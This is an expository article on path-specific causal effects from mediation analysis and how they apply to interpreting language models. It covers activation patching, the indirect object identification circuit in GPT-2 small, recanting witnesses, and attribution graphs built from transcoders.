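# Path-specific causal effects and the attribution of model outputs to internal routes

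## Neural networks as causal graphs, and what patching measures

A path-specific causal effect is the part of a cause's influence on an outcome that travels along chosen routes through the variables in between. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that epidemiologists and social scientists use to work out how a treatment produces its known effect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, have adopted the idea and much of its vocabulary. They explain a language model's output with a diagram in which arrows, often labeled with numbers, run from an input word through a handful of internal parts to the output.

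Anyone who publishes such a diagram is claiming that the output came "through" those parts, meaning that if a part had taken a different value, the output would have differed by a certain amount. Showing that the parts carry relevant information isn't enough to support this claim. For some years researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read facts about a sentence off a model's internal state. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, objected that a network can hold information by coincidence and never use it. Measuring a part's effect on the output also requires choosing which value to compare against and what state the rest of the model should be in. Much of the disagreement about scoring routes comes from people making these choices differently, sometimes without noticing that they have made them.

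### The model as a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable, an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and an equation that computes each variable from its causes. In medicine the researcher has to argue for the graph and estimate the equations from data. A neural network comes with both. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the network's own computation graph as the full causal graph of how an input becomes an output. It is a deterministic graph, too: the same prompt produces the same internal values and the same output scores every time. (The variety in a chatbot's answers comes from drawing words at random according to those scores, which happens afterwards.)

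Language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each position in the text then has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes up through the layers. A layer does two things to it. Its attention heads fetch information from earlier positions: each head computes a set of weights over those positions (its attention pattern), takes a weighted mixture of what it finds there, and adds the result to the stream. Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which is a small network that works on each position separately, adds a result of its own. In outline:

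stream after attention = stream before + the outputs of all the heads

stream after the MLP = stream after attention + the output of the MLP

After the last layer, a normalisation step and a final matrix turn the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits have a higher predicted probability of coming next.

Because the heads add their outputs to the stream, the term "stream before" carries everything from the lower layers straight past them. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that every component in a transformer therefore has a bypass. For a head, the bypass is the incoming stream plus all the other heads in its layer, and for an MLP, it is the stream to which the MLP adds its output. Replacing one head's output gives the layers above a mixture of that head's new contribution and the old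 contributions from everything else. Those layers are nonlinear, so the effect of the new contribution can depend on the old ones.

Researchers have some freedom in what they count as a component. Mueller and colleagues list whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions in activation space that don't line up with any particular neuron. Learned features usually belong to that last group. To find them, researchers train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active directions, hoping that each direction matches something a person can name. The features become part of the graph only when someone attaches the auxiliary network to it. The arithmetic below is the same for all of these choices, so here a component is any internal part whose value one can replace.

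### Activation patching

The standard way to replace a value is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A researcher picks a second prompt that differs in the respect of interest, such as "The Louvre is in", runs the model on it, and saves the internal activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and lets the model recompute everything downstream. The researcher measures how much the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change, and repeats the process for every component of interest.

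The prompt under study is the clean input, x, and the altered prompt is the counterfactual input, x'. The choice of x' determines which components patching can detect. Patching from the Louvre prompt finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence finds those that track the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds those that select which fact about the landmark to recall. A component whose value is the same on both prompts scores exactly zero, even if the model would do badly without it. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find whatever part of the model registers that the answer should be a country.

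An older technique, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero and needs no second prompt. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual average. Patching measures the effect of a difference that the researcher chose by picking the two prompts.

Patching can be done in either direction. Noising runs the model on the clean input and inserts a counterfactual value, while denoising runs it on the counterfactual input and inserts a clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. They add that the two are not symmetric, a point they consider underrated.

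Measuring the effect of a patch requires expressing the output as a number. The usual choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, and equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it partly because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it because the final stream is a sum of contributions, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that sum. A component can therefore easily add 1 to the logit difference but cannot easily add 20 percentage points to a probability. By their estimate, adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

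The choice of metric can change a component's measured effect. Suppose only two answers are possible, the logit difference on x' is −4, and two components each add 2 to it on x, bringing it to 0. Measured in logits, each component has an effect of 2, whichever way one patches. Measured in probability, denoising one component raises the right answer from about 2% to 12%, a change of 10 points, while noising it lowers the right answer from 50% to 12%, a change of 38 points. The gap comes entirely from the curve that converts logits into probabilities.

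A patch that only damages the model can improve the logit difference and look like a success, because the model often strongly favours the wrong answer on the counterfactual input and the damage can lower that answer's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

### Three effects and their names

Write Y(x) for the outcome on input x, and M(x) for the value that component M takes on x. Then Y(x', M(x)) is the outcome when the model runs on x' with M set to its value from x. Three differences do most of the work:

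- Total effect: TE = Y(x) − Y(x')
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x')
- Total indirect effect: TIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x'))

Denoising one component measures its pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising it measures its total indirect effect (TIE). TIE minus PIE is the interaction term, the part of the component's effect that depends on the activations in the rest of the model.

The formulas predate the transformer. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself alter how well the drug works. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. The PIE and the TIE both measure how much of the recovery runs through the aspirin. The PIE is the effect of withholding the drug but giving the aspirin that the patient would have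 taken under treatment. If aspirin alone does nothing, the patient stays ill and the PIE is zero. The TIE is the recovery lost when the patient gets the drug without the aspirin. This patient then doesn't recover at all, so the TIE equals the whole effect. Both results are correct, because the aspirin helps only when the drug is present.

For a single patient, Y(x', M(x)) is largely hypothetical. Evaluating it means knowing how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated, which would require observing the same patient both with and without treatment. Statisticians have to rely on assumptions instead. A network can be run on both inputs, so we can compute the quantity directly by saving the activation M(x) from the run on x and inserting it into the run on x'.

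Vig and colleagues built on this when they brought mediation analysis into language-model research in 2020. Mueller and colleagues credit that work with popularising causal interpretability and encouraging later efforts to attribute behaviours to specific neurons and heads. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They took the ratio as the outcome and measured its proportional change, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". This is denoising, so the indirect effect they report is a PIE.

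Vig and colleagues tested attention heads on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and across models the heads' separate effects summed to within about 11% of their joint effect. In the same small GPT-2, the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, but changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues read this gap as synergy between neurons. Some of it probably is, but the measurement scale alone could produce a gap this large. A ratio of probabilities is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. A total effect of 112 corresponds to a shift of about 4.7 in the logit difference, and if thousands of small contributions make up that shift, their separate proportional effects sum to roughly 4.7. On the pronoun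 sentences the total effect was only about 0.25, and the exponential is nearly linear over so small a range. The contrast between heads and neurons is therefore weaker evidence about the model than it looks.

Papers use "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for two different quantities, so two papers can report different NIEs for the same head on the same prompts. Robins and Greenland defined the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect in 1992. Pearl kept the definition but changed "pure" to "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives both names, as in "Pure (aka Natural) Direct Effect". Pearl's NIE is therefore the PIE above, and Vig and colleagues follow Pearl. But *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) uses the formula of the TIE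 for its "natural indirect effect". So do Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026), who explain in a footnote that they are following a 2013 paper by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The plain "indirect effect" in the survey by Mueller and colleagues also has the noising form.

Pearl proved that the TIE for the change from x' to x is the PIE for the reverse change, with the sign flipped. This helps explain why the two are confused. In a linear system, reversing the change only flips the sign of the effect, so the PIE and TIE are equal and a single name would do. In a nonlinear system, they can differ.

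### Two toy models

Two small examples show the directions in which it can shift. In both, components A and B are in parallel between input and output, and each is 0 on x' and 1 on x. Neither affects the other, so component A and the route through A are equivalent here.

In the product example, Y = A + B + 2AB. Each component adds 1 on its own, and Y gains another 2 when both are on.

In the saturating example, Y = ReLU(A+B) − ReLU(A+B−1), where ReLU(t) is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. For the values used here, this equals min(1, A+B), so either component alone brings Y to its maximum of 1, and adding the other has no further effect.

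| Run | A | B | Y, product example | Y, saturating example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual input x' | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean input x | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In the product example, the total effect is 4. Denoising A raises the outcome from 0 to 1, so the PIE of A is 1. Noising A lowers the outcome from 4 to 1, so the TIE of A is 3. In the saturating example, the total effect is 1, the PIE of A is 1 − 0 = 1, and the TIE of A is 1 − 1 = 0.

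B has the same scores by symmetry, and neither set of scores adds up to the total. In the product example, the two PIEs sum to 2 and the two TIEs to 6, against a total of 4. In the saturating example, the PIEs sum to 2 and the TIEs to 0, against a total of 1. Neither measure is therefore consistently larger than the other. A researcher who ran only noising would report that A and B have no effect in the saturating example, although together they produce the whole effect.

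These numerical examples resemble the logic gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to make the same point. If the output needs both A *and* B, denoising only one restores nothing, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If either A *or* B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising only one changes nothing. The saturating example is exactly an OR gate. The product example is like an AND gate, except that each part still contributes something alone.

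Scores are harder to interpret when components act in sequence than when they act side by side. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and promotes "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head is still processing the wrong words, because the neuron's saved value comes from a run in which the head had copied "Nobel". A component's score thus includes the effects of components upstream. In a plain chain, where each part feeds only the next, every part scores the full effect, so adding the scores would count the same effect repeatedly.

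### The IOI circuit

The real circuit discussed most often in this literature contains both side-by-side parts and chains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. One can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had an average probability of 49%.

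GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of them and sorted these into seven classes. Their counterfactual prompts keep the rest of the sentence but replace Mary, John and John with three unrelated names, which removes both the original names and the repetition.

| Class of head | Number | Works at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John"; signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
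| Previous-token | 2 | "went", just after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position along |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Use that copied information to produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Carry the signal to the end and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
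| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Push down the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Mostly take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

The longest route in the table runs from the previous-token heads through the induction heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers to the output. It is somewhat like the AND gate. The S-inhibition heads contribute by keeping the name movers from copying "John", which helps only if "Mary" is there to copy. If we patch their clean output into a prompt about three other people, the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

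The backup heads are nearer to the OR gate. Wang and colleagues found them by accident when they knocked out all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this. Only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers. They guess that the negative name movers hedge, which would limit the penalty in training when the model is confident and wrong.

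The circuit is the closest thing the field has to a known answer, but it is incomplete. Its 26 heads preserve 87% of the logit difference when every other head is knocked out. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact in this test, and when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

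## How the effect along one route is defined

The PIE and the TIE measure the effect through a component, which usually lies on many routes. For example, an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit reads from several earlier heads and feeds several later ones, so its score covers all the routes through it. Measuring the effect along a single route requires changing only what travels along that route. Statisticians have had a rule for doing this in linear systems for about a century.

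### The product rule for linear systems

According to *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014), the geneticist Sewall Wright was the first to use causal graphs, which he applied to linear models. Each arrow in such a graph has a path coefficient, which is the amount the receiving variable changes when the sending variable rises by one unit and the receiver's other causes stay fixed. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives the effect along that path, and adding the effects of all the paths gives the total effect.

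The rule follows from substitution. Take the components A and B of the toy models and add an arrow from A to B, so that the input X reaches the output Y by three routes: X → A → Y, X → B → Y, and X → A → B → Y. With linear equations,

A = αX

B = βX + γA

Y = δA + εB

and substituting for A and B gives

Y = (αδ + βε + αγε)X

Each term in the bracket is the product for one route. If A = X, B = ½X + ½A and Y = A + B, the products are 1, ½ and ½. Moving X from 0 to 1 raises Y by 2, the sum of these products. A route contributes the same amount regardless of what the other routes carry, so switching it off changes Y by the same amount as switching it on, in the opposite direction.

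If the equations for A and B stay the same but Y = A + B + 2AB, as in the product example, A and B still go from 0 to 1, and Y goes from 0 to 4. The arrow from A to Y no longer has a single coefficient, because raising A by one unit adds 1 + 2B to Y, which is 1 when B is 0 and 3 when B is 1. The three products sum to 2 with the coefficients at x' and to 6 with those at x.

The rule also fails under saturation. In the original saturating example, each arrow into Y has a coefficient of 1 while the other component is off and 0 once it is on. The products therefore do not add up to the total effect, just as the PIEs and TIEs did not.

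### Switching a route on

Pearl extended path analysis to nonlinear systems by defining effects without coefficients. Holding variables fixed can't isolate the path X → A → B → Y, since A and B both have to change to transmit the effect. Pearl's definition instead changes the values each variable receives. The researcher chooses a set of edges, sets the input to x, and recomputes the model from the input upwards. Each variable receives the sender's newly computed value along a chosen edge, and the sender's value on x' along any other edge. The path-specific effect is the resulting output minus the output on x'. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses the same definition.

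For the route X → A → B → Y in the nonlinear example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A receives X = 1 along a chosen edge, so A = 1.
2. B receives A = 1 along a chosen edge but X = 0 along an excluded one, so B = ½.
3. Y receives B = ½ along a chosen edge but A = 0 along an excluded one, so Y = 0 + ½ + 0 = ½.
4. The output on x' is 0, so the effect along the route is ½.

The effect is Y(A(x'), B(x', A(x))) − Y(x'). Component A has two values in this formula, 1 as an input to B and 0 as an input to Y.

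One can also start from the clean run and switch a route off, letting only that route carry the value from x'. This is Pearl's definition with the two inputs exchanged and the sign reversed. The two versions give different scores:

| Route | Gained by switching it on, from x' | Lost by switching it off, from x |
|---|---|---|
| X → A → Y | 1 | 3 |
| X → B → Y | ½ | 1½ |
| X → A → B → Y | ½ | 1½ |
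| Sum | 2 | 6 |

The scores add up to less than the total effect of 4 in one column and more than 4 in the other, by the same amounts as the component scores in the original product example. A component's score also may not equal the sum of the scores of its own routes. Denoising A sets it to 1 for both of its receivers, which gives B = ½ and Y = 2½. The two routes through A score 1 and ½ when switched on separately. The remaining 1 arises because their signals multiply at Y.

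Switching the routes one after another, and leaving each in its new state, makes their scores add up to the total effect in any order, but the individual scores depend on the order. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes such a sequence for a graph with four routes. In the example here, switching on X → A → Y, then X → A → B → Y, then X → B → Y gives scores of 1, 1½ and 1½, which sum to 4. The opposite order also gives a sum of 4, but X → A → Y scores 3 and the other two score ½ each.

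### The recanting witness

Everything so far assumes that we know the equations. In medicine and the social sciences nobody knows them, and for many routes no amount of data is enough to determine the effect without them.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses the example of a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet of tips. The workshops may reduce depression by four routes. They may help people find a job. They may make people more confident, which may lift their mood both directly and by helping them find a job. They may also work in some way that involves neither confidence nor employment.

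Suppose we want the workshop's effect through confidence and then a job. When looking for work, each participant would need the confidence of someone who attended the workshop, but in every other respect the confidence of someone who only got the booklet. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their testimony, it has to take one value along one path and a different value along another.

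The criterion is easy to check on a graph. A variable R, other than the treatment itself, is a recanting witness if

- a chosen path leads from the treatment to R,
- a chosen path leads from R to the outcome, and
- another path from R to the outcome is excluded.

The graph is shaped like a kite. One path leads from the treatment to R, then splits into two routes to the outcome, one chosen and one excluded. Avin and colleagues proved that when a recanting witness is present, even every possible experiment on the variables cannot determine the effect. If there is no recanting witness and no hidden variable influences two of the observed ones, the experiments are enough to determine it.

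Small differences in the graph can determine whether a path-specific effect is identifiable. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Suppose we want the drug's effect on survival with the use of antibiotics kept as it would have been without the drug. This effect is not identifiable, because pneumonia also harms survival directly, which makes it a recanting witness. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identifiable, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. In the workshop trial, confidence is a recanting witness for both routes that pass through it, so neither route's effect is identifiable. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* treats the effects along the two routes that avoid confidence as identifiable in a graph of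 this shape, under the usual assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) defines the effect along the route through the later mediator alone with the earlier mediator at its untreated value throughout, so the earlier mediator never has to take two values.

The proof by Avin and colleagues rests on two populations that no experiment can tell apart. Each consists of three equally common types of people, and R is a yes-or-no response to treatment:

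| Type | All-flip population: R untreated → treated | One-flip population: R untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both populations, R is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people. A trial can measure only those fractions, because no one is observed both with and without treatment. Let V copy R, and let the outcome Y be 1 if R is 1, V is 1, or a fair coin lands heads. In both populations, Y is then 1 for five sixths of people without treatment and two thirds with treatment.

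For the effect along treatment → R → V → Y, V follows the treated value of R, while Y also receives the untreated value of R directly. In the all-flip population, one of those two values is always 1, so Y is 1 for everybody and the route raises the outcome by a sixth. In the one-flip population, people of type 3 have 0 for both, so Y is still 1 for five sixths of people and the route has no effect. A larger trial wouldn't show which population is being studied, and neither would randomising R and V as well.

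The problem does not arise in linear systems, as Avin and colleagues mention in closing, because Wright's rule needs only the coefficients and not which people flip. Hidden variables make the problem worse in nonlinear systems. If an unmeasured trait affects both the mediator and the outcome, the two can recant jointly even though neither does so alone. Steen and Vansteelandt describe Shpitser's extended criterion, which covers this case.

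### Nodes, edges and whole routes

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen distinguish three increasingly precise kinds of intervention. A node intervention sets a variable to one value for all its consequences, as an ordinary trial does. An edge intervention sets it to different values for different direct consequences. For example, if smoking damaged the heart only through nicotine, switching a smoker to nicotine-free cigarettes would have the same effect on the heart as quitting, but smoking's other consequences would remain. A path intervention sets a variable to a value that applies only along one entire route leading from it.

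An edge intervention in this sense uses values fixed in advance. It can't separate X → A → Y from X → A → B → Y by assigning values to X, because both routes leave X by the same edge. Pearl's construction can separate them because it lets the excluded edge from A to Y carry the value A would have had on x'. This makes it a path intervention in this terminology.

Pearl's construction cannot isolate some sets of routes if we can only choose edges. In one such graph, X feeds A and B, both feed C, C feeds D and E, and both of those feed Y. We want only the routes X → A → C → D → Y and X → B → C → E → Y. Together they use every edge in the graph, so choosing their edges also includes X → A → C → E → Y and X → B → C → D → Y. A path intervention isolates the two routes we want by computing C twice, from A(x) and B(x') for D and from A(x') and B(x) for E. If C = A + B, D and E copy C, Y = DE, and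 A and B each go from 0 to 1, then choosing all the edges gives an output of 4, while the two routes alone give 1.

A question about patients can have the same structure without mentioning routes. In one example from Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, doctors give patients a first treatment, check a health measure, and use it to choose a second treatment. The question is how patients who got one pair of treatments would have fared under a different pair. The doctors' decision depended on the actual health measure, while the hypothetical outcome depends on what that measure would have been under the other first treatment. No edge intervention expresses this question, and the study can't answer it even if it accounts for all confounding.

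Identifying the effect of a node intervention requires only assumptions that an ideal trial could test. Edge interventions that give a variable conflicting values also require assumptions about how a person's responses under different treatments are related. Path interventions that don't reduce to edge interventions can't be identified even with those assumptions. Effects with a recanting witness belong to this last group.

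### Why the problem disappears in a network

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen allow an exception for units such as "logic gates in a digital circuit", where we may be able to establish how the same unit responds to conflicting inputs. A neural network is a unit of this kind. We can save the activations from both inputs, recompute any component as often as needed, and give each receiver the version that the definition requires. Path patching does this. If we had the same access to people, we could test each of the three types with and without treatment and see which population we were in.

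The recanting witness therefore doesn't prevent us from computing a path-specific effect in a network, and neither does the hourglass, although it requires more bookkeeping. Each of these effects has a definite value once we specify the model, the two inputs, the components and the output measure. Computing all of them can still be infeasible. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes before counting MLPs and token positions.

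Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that denoising computes a path-specific effect, the PIE, with no error, even though the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every component. Scoring an MLP alone requires the incoming stream to have its value from x when the MLP reads it, and its value from x' when it bypasses the MLP. They cite the result of Avin and colleagues that standard experiments can't recover the effect along the target path, but that result is about experiments that give each variable one value at a time. Patching isn't restricted in that way, as their first proposition shows. Denoising combines the component's output from x with a bypass from x', which is exactly what Pearl's definition prescribes when the bypass edges are excluded.

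Their real concern is the interaction term, which is separate from the recanting witness. In the original product example, A and B are in parallel and there is no recanting witness, yet each has an interaction of 2. In a linear network with skip connections, every component has a recanting witness upstream, but every interaction is zero. The witness determines whether outsiders could estimate an effect from experiments, while the interaction determines whether effects add up. An interaction also does not make the TIE a less exact measure of a route. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE the effect that flows exclusively through the component, but the TIE is also a path-specific effect for the same edges, with x as the reference instead of x' and the sign reversed.

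The researcher first chooses which components and inputs to use, then decides whether to switch the route on or off and what values the rest of the model should have meanwhile. The resulting scores may not sum to the total effect.

### The objection to two worlds at once

Some statisticians reject path-specific effects even for graphs without a recanting witness. Take the simplest case, where a treatment affects an outcome both directly and through a mediator. The outcome under treatment, with the mediator as it would have been without treatment, is a state that nobody is ever in. To estimate its average, statisticians combine two things they can observe:

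P(Y(a, M(a')) = y) = Σₘ P(y | a, m) P(m | a')

The formula averages the outcome under a over the values m of the mediator, weighting each value by its probability under a'. It is correct only if people's mediator values under a' are unrelated to how their outcomes would respond to treatment a and a given mediator value. Nobody can check this assumption, because the same person is never observed under both a and a'. Steen and Vansteelandt note that a causal graph with independent error terms already implies it, so researchers who adopt such a model accept the assumption even though no trial has tested it. Robins's alternative class of models contains only assumptions about what would happen under one intervention at a time, which an ideal trial could test.

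One reply is to turn the imaginary state into a possible experiment. In a 2001 paper, Pearl asked whether the drug in the aspirin example would still work if the manufacturer stopped it from causing headaches. Robins and colleagues, who trace their approach to a thought experiment in that paper, split the treatment into components on an expanded graph, each acting along its own routes. The components always occur together in ordinary life, as nicotine and smoke do in a cigarette. If someone could supply them separately, an ordinary trial with one component present and the other absent would measure the effect, with no need for two worlds. It would then be possible to test the assumption that each component acts only along its routes in the graph. Effects defined this way are called separable effects. They don't solve the problem of a recanting witness, because a person still has only one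 level of confidence even when the treatment is split.

The objection is much weaker for networks, since the two-world state is a run that anyone can carry out and repeat. But there may be no prompt that produces this state, so a critic can still reasonably ask what we can learn from it about the model in normal use. As a check based on separable effects, one could replace the standard IOI counterfactual with prompts that change the names but keep the repetition, or that keep the first two names but replace the second occurrence of the repeated name with a third name. If one route responded only to the repetition and another only to the names, these prompts should reproduce the effects that patching predicts for each route. Where they don't, either the routes aren't separable in this way or no prompt can produce the patched state.

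Another approach uses randomised interventional effects, which don't follow individuals. *Heterogeneous Mediation Analysis for Cox Proportional Hazards Model With Multiple Mediators* defines them for survival times by giving each mediator a random draw from the distribution it would have under a given treatment, among people with the same covariates. Since the draw needn't match the value a given person would have had, the definition doesn't require joint knowledge of what would happen to that person under two different treatments. With several mediators, one can draw each separately, or draw them jointly to preserve the associations between them.

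The randomised effect measures something different from the path-specific effect. If we replace V in the same two populations with a random draw, first from its untreated distribution and then from its treated one, while R keeps its untreated value, the share of people with Y = 1 falls from 17/18 to 16/18. The randomised effect is −1/18 in both populations, while the path-specific effect is +1/6 in one and 0 in the other. In the all-flip population, the randomised effect even has the wrong sign for what the route does to the people in it, because the random draw breaks the link between each person's two values of R. In a network, patching in an activation from a randomly chosen counterfactual prompt, instead of the one matched to the clean prompt, breaks the same kind of link.

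## The view that routes can be read off a linearised model

Wright's product rule applies only to linear systems. A language model isn't linear, but on any one prompt we can hold its nonlinear parts at the values they take there, and the rest is linear. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic turned this idea into a method and called the resulting diagram an attribution graph. Several other groups have since adopted the method.

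Unlike activation patching, the method needs only one prompt and no guess about which parts matter. It also takes little compute, because a backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find derivatives, gives all the arrows into one node at once. The compute therefore grows with the number of active features, not the number of routes. Because nothing interacts in the frozen model, the route scores add up to the output, unlike the PIEs and TIEs of the toy models.

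### Building the graph

The MLP layers are the hardest part to linearise, because the influence of one feature on another through an MLP depends on everything else the MLP reads. A transcoder gets around this. It is an auxiliary network that reads an MLP's input h and predicts the MLP's output by way of a large set of features, few of which are active at once:

activations: a = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

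predicted output = W_dec a + b_dec

The bracketed expression is each feature's pre-activation. The function f sets a feature to zero if its pre-activation is below a threshold and otherwise leaves the value unchanged. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it reads from the input, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the output. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation, so no MLP remains between one feature and the next, whereas a sparse autoencoder only re-describes the activations at one place. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced circuits of this kind, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also combined transcoders with the linear part of attention.

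Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. For an 18-layer research model, they trained versions with up to 10 million features, and the largest had about 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they went up to 30 million features, and the largest version had about 235 active features per token and an error of about 21.7%.

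Those errors compound. When transcoder predictions replaced every MLP output, the research model's top guess matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which the researchers had filtered to remove easy ones. So for the prompt under study, they add back the exact difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction, as a constant. Each constant becomes an error node, which has arrows going out but none coming in, so a route traced back to it ends there, unexplained.

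Next they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors. A head with a fixed pattern takes a fixed weighted mixture of earlier positions, which is a linear operation. The result, which they call the local replacement model, reproduces every activation and logit of the original model on this prompt. Because this match holds by construction, it isn't evidence that the two models would respond to a change in the same way.

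The arrow from a source s to a target t then has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation on the prompt and w(s→t), the virtual weight, is the amount by which the target's pre-activation rises for each unit of the source. Finding the virtual weight means carrying the source's decoder vector up through the frozen model and taking its dot product with the target's encoder vector. The vector can go straight up the residual stream or through any sequence of heads, and the virtual weight is the sum over all these ways. A single arrow can therefore bundle together a huge number of the head-by-head routes counted in the previous section. Heads aren't nodes in this graph, and a route is a sequence of features.

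The arrows into a feature, plus its biases, sum exactly to its pre-activation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, call this "a complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. It accounts completely for the values on this prompt. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), who build such graphs for image generators in *DifFRACT*, add that the model is linear only while the set of active features stays fixed, which is the condition that matters for effects.

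The choice of transcoder also affects which routes appear in the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A graph built from cross-layer transcoders collapses the chain into features at layer 1. The average route has 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph. Shorter routes are easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the real model does reinforce the concept layer by layer, the shorter graph misdescribes the mechanism.

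### Three routes to an acronym

Their main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional. The graph has three main routes, one for each letter:

- Features for "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the first place.
- Features for "Analytics" activate a feature that promotes an A in the second place.
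- Features for "Group" activate features that promote a G in the last place.

All three routes then lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole, and from there to the output. Each step stands for a group of features that the researchers judged to have the same role and merged by hand. Arrows also run directly from the word features to the output, representing influence that goes through attention heads without passing through another feature. When the researchers suppressed these groups in the real model, the effects broadly matched those expected from the graph.

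Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by less predictable routes. One carries the rough size of the two numbers, another a moderately precise estimate, and a third only the last digits. The last-digit route runs through features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these promote sums ending in 5. A researcher using activation patching would have needed to suspect this split before they could choose prompts that reveal it. The linearised model therefore has an advantage over patching for generating hypotheses.

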